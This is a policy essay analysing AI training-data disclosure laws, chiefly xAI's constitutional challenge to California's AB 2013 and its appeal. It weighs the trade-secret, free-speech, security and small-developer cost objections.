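Business buyers can often protect themselves. A hospital can refuse to sign a contract until the seller answers its questions. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have also promised to cover some customers' costs if a copyright owner sues over the use of their models. A buyer with that promise has much less need to know what was in the training data.

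The novelist has no contract with the developer, and the EU's AI Office has said that it won't check for particular works such as hers. It could hardly do so on its own initiative, since it would have to know which of billions of documents matter to which of millions of people. People recognise their own work and names far better than a regulator can. Likewise, a security team that had trouble with one model would see at once why it mattered that the model had helped train another.

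Officials also sometimes fail to act on the information they have. America's car safety regulator did nothing when an insurer warned it about Firestone tyres. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people need information about AI systems "as both consumers and citizens", and citizens have to judge the regulator as well as the company.

For some facts, however, confidential reporting would work nearly as well as public disclosure. Very few members of the public could act on the exact proportions of code and conversation in a dataset, but a trained official could use them to check the developer's other claims. For these facts, the objection narrows the developer's duty to one of informing officials.

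### xAI's lawsuit

On December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. On January 16 it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against xAI while the case went on. xAI had posted a short disclosure as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic also posted disclosures but didn't sue.

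xAI made three constitutional claims.

xAI's first argument is that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. xAI argues that a secret's value lies in keeping others out, so forced publication destroys that value. For example, it says, most developers might get legal data from the courts' own websites, so one that also thought to use Justia, a free legal site, would have an advantage until its rivals found out.

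xAI adds that it began building its datasets in 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and that the law reaches back to models released in 2022. Sokhansanj agrees that this could strengthen the claim. But it does so only for old models. Monsanto itself lost its claim over data that it submitted after the law had warned it that the government might disclose them, and a developer that trains a model in 2027 will have had years of warning.

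The second claim was based on the First Amendment, which protects people from being silenced and from being forced to speak, even if they are forced to state only facts. xAI argued that the law dictates what the company must say. It also argued that the law favours some viewpoints, because it exempts models for security, aircraft and national defence, and because a legislative analysis referred to data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases".

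Finally, xAI called the law too vague to obey. AB 2013 never defines "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a "high-level summary" should run to 100 words or 100 pages. (OpenAI settled on about 260 words.)

### The March ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. On the property claim, he accepted that details of datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading", and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) its "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI may be able to fix this, since courts can receive evidence about real secrets under seal. On the vagueness claim, he thought the twelve listed topics gave enough guidance, and noted that xAI had used the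 word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

The speech claim was harder. American courts test disclosure laws by one of three standards, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out:

| Standard | Where courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law falls |
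| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more regulation than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | The law usually survives |

The outcome therefore depended first on whether a training data summary is commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes Bernal's ruling at length. He reasoned that a summary doesn't offer anything for sale, but it tells people about a product they might use. For instance, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it for medicine. He rejected the viewpoint argument because the line about bias came from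 a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator, and because nothing in the statute is meant to change what models output.

He then chose *Central Hudson* over the easier *Zauderer* test, since the Supreme Court has mostly limited *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he also said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", because later evidence might show that high-level summaries do little for consumers or that the law demands too much.

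If a summary as thin as OpenAI's satisfies California's law, developers give up no trade secrets, but consumers learn almost nothing. Requiring enough detail to be useful would strengthen the state's case that the law benefits consumers, but also xAI's case that it takes trade secrets. The best solution is probably to ask for facts that are useful and not very secret, such as the names of the earlier models that wrote the training examples.

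### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which even Bernal had said was not enough, and that he had ruled for the state on the speculation that it might find a better one later.

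California answered in July that giving the public this information is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Popular AI reports that the state's lawyers also said xAI still hadn't named a specific secret it would have to reveal.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology urged the court in a brief to apply *Zauderer*. xAI had argued that speech isn't commercial if the company has no economic motive for it. The brief replies that drug companies have no economic motive to mention side effects either, but courts regularly treat those statements as commercial. It also distinguishes a 2024 case xAI relies on, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. That law made companies take positions on disputed subjects in categories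 the state had chosen, while AB 2013 lets developers describe their data in their own words.

Both sides have compared training data to ingredients, and the comparison gives each a little support. Food companies must list their ingredients, but they don't have to disclose the quantities, and they can list some of the most valuable ingredients as "natural flavors." But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients in order of weight, which the state could then publish. xAI cites that case, and it is a serious precedent. It supports keeping the recipe private more than it supports disclosing no sources at all, because a high-level summary reveals much less than a ranked list.

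The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question was fair, because the summaries AB 2013 requires must include the twelve topics but are not limited to them. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Developers must post their summaries in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case. The Ninth Circuit's decision on this appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

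The standard the court applies could matter far more than the result. If the court struck the law down under strict scrutiny, nearly any disclosure law, on AI or anything else, could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be obvious targets, as would a U.S. House bill directing the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on training data.

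Sending the information to officials instead might not solve the problem. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to assess their products' risks to children, even though the assessments would have gone to the Attorney General in confidence. The speech objection is mostly about what the state makes a company say, and a narrower audience doesn't change that. A win for xAI would mean that the state can't force developers to publish in this way, but they could still owe the public disclosure.

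### The climate ruling

In the same month, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws that apply to thousands of companies. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change. The US Chamber of Commerce had challenged both as compelled speech.

According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit is letting California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. For now, the state may not require them to report indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk.

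The arguments in January suggest that the most likely reasons for the split are the burden of reporting and the judgment it requires. Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* notes that the judges kept returning to the burden of reporting indirect emissions. A company can read its own fuel and electricity bills, but it has to estimate what thousands of suppliers and customers emit. The parties also argued over whether the reports were purely factual and uncontroversial, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). A forecast of how climate change will affect a business is closer to an opinion than a fuel bill is. Both burden and judgment have rough equivalents in AI.

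| Climate duty | Result | Nearest AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own emissions and purchased energy | Allowed | Which datasets and earlier models the developer used |
| Indirect emissions | Paused | What went into the datasets and models of other companies further back |
| Climate-related financial risk | Paused | How dangerous the developer thinks its model could be |

Sokhansanj and Arnold had given legislators similar advice in June. They recommended asking for facts rather than judgments, tying those facts to a product, and not making companies adopt the state's view of a disputed question. In the statement imagined earlier for the test case, "We have not tested whether either model can attack computer systems" is a fact about the developer's own conduct, but "People who run computer systems should assume that this one can" is a warning based on a prediction, and a court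 might treat it much more harshly. The Ninth Circuit has struck down compulsory cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk, though it upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones.

So the most plausible version of the speech objection leaves developers with a duty to disclose facts, but makes it hard to compel them to disclose predictions. Unfortunately, the predictions are what people defending a network would most like to read.

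### How much secrecy the trade secret objection supports

Developers' secrets vary in value. xAI itself concedes that the questions about copyright and personal information would take its secrets only if they require more than a "yes" or "no".

The developer can also answer the novelist's question with just a yes or a no. A rival could abuse a right to ask such questions by submitting one page from each of 10,000 websites to work out which ones the developer had used. The developer could prevent most of this by answering only people who can show they own the work or are named in the document.

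Delaying disclosure also weakens the objection. Suppose a secret source earns a developer an extra $10 million a month, and rivals would find it by themselves after a year. Publishing on the day of release would cost the developer $120 million, but publishing nine months later would cost $30 million. That delay is a good compromise for facts about old copying, since American law gives the novelist three years to sue over copyright. But a hospital choosing a model this month couldn't wait nine months for facts about present danger, and neither could a security team.

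### Facts that could help attackers

Sometimes sharing details even with a trusted reader may be too risky. OpenAI and Anthropic models have found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The companies told the US government, and in early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause the research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the details, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

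Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, responded in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

If she is right, secrecy only delays discovery by others. Suppose five other groups could find a given weakness, each with a 3% chance in any month. The chance that none of them finds it is 63% after three months but 16% after a year. Software companies often get 90 days to repair a flaw before the person who found it publishes. That can be long enough for a web browser, but replacing a widely used cipher takes years, and the US government's plan for moving to ciphers that can resist quantum computers runs to 2035. The people who maintain the affected systems therefore need to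 be told early, while the public can wait much longer for the details.

Telling only the government has its own danger. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer that some weaknesses stay unrepaired. It reportedly kept a flaw in Windows to itself for more than five years. In 2017 an unknown group published the NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw, and the WannaCry attack used the flaw and disrupted hospitals across Britain.

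The reasoning about disclosing cryptographic weaknesses also applies when an account of a model's training would show others how to build a dangerous ability. If a developer found that one set of 10,000 exercises had taught its model to break ciphers, publishing the exercises would be reckless. Disclosing that the model has the ability, and whether it came from special training or general skill at mathematics, would be less risky and would tell people whether to expect the same from other models. OpenAI and Anthropic have already told the public that the cryptographic weaknesses exist. The security objection justifies withholding details that would help others build the ability, sometimes for a long time, but it is a poor reason to hide the ability itself or omit the name of an ordinary earlier model.

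### The cost to small developers

AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies. The best-known objection on their behalf concerns a stricter bill, AB 412, which would have required developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data and answer owners who asked about them. That is close to what the novelist wants. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2025) said in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* that the bill "threatened small developers" in the name of transparency, and welcomed its delay beyond 2025.

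The objection is strong against any duty to identify every copyrighted work. The US Copyright Office's public catalogue lists titles and owners but not the texts, so a developer can't simply compare its data with the catalogue. A person spending one second on each page would need more than 31 years without a break to look at a billion web pages.

Searching for a text that the owner supplies is far cheaper. Infini-gram, a search tool released in 2024, needs about 7 bytes of storage per token. An index of 10 trillion tokens would take 70 terabytes, which is very little for a large developer. A small developer with 200 billion tokens would need 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one disk. Staff would still have to answer requests and check who was asking, so a small company might reasonably charge a fee or share the service with others.

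Describing one's own data costs even less. The Hugging Face employee who wrote model cards for other people's models spent about 40 minutes on each. Suppose a full summary takes two weeks of work, or 80 hours at $75 an hour. The total of $6,000 would be 2% of revenue for a company with $300,000 in annual revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue could spend a hundred times as much, and it would be only 0.006% of revenue. A fixed duty therefore burdens small companies more, but at this cost it is unlikely to put many of them out of business.

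The European summaries support the same conclusion, since small and open developers wrote most of the best ones. These developers may have found it easy because they had chosen well-documented data from the start. xAI complains that the cost rises with the age of the model, which is believable because developers must reconstruct records that nobody kept. That is a reason to ask for less disclosure about old models and to make developers keep records for new ones. xAI's own claim of hardship is not convincing, however. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology point out that xAI called the law "economically devastating" without saying what compliance would cost, and that it has since been valued at $250 billion.

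The EU already lets small companies list fewer web domains. A hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's model could likewise link to the original developer's summary and describe only what they added. For a small developer that trained on another model's outputs, the most useful disclosure may be a single line giving that model's name and version.
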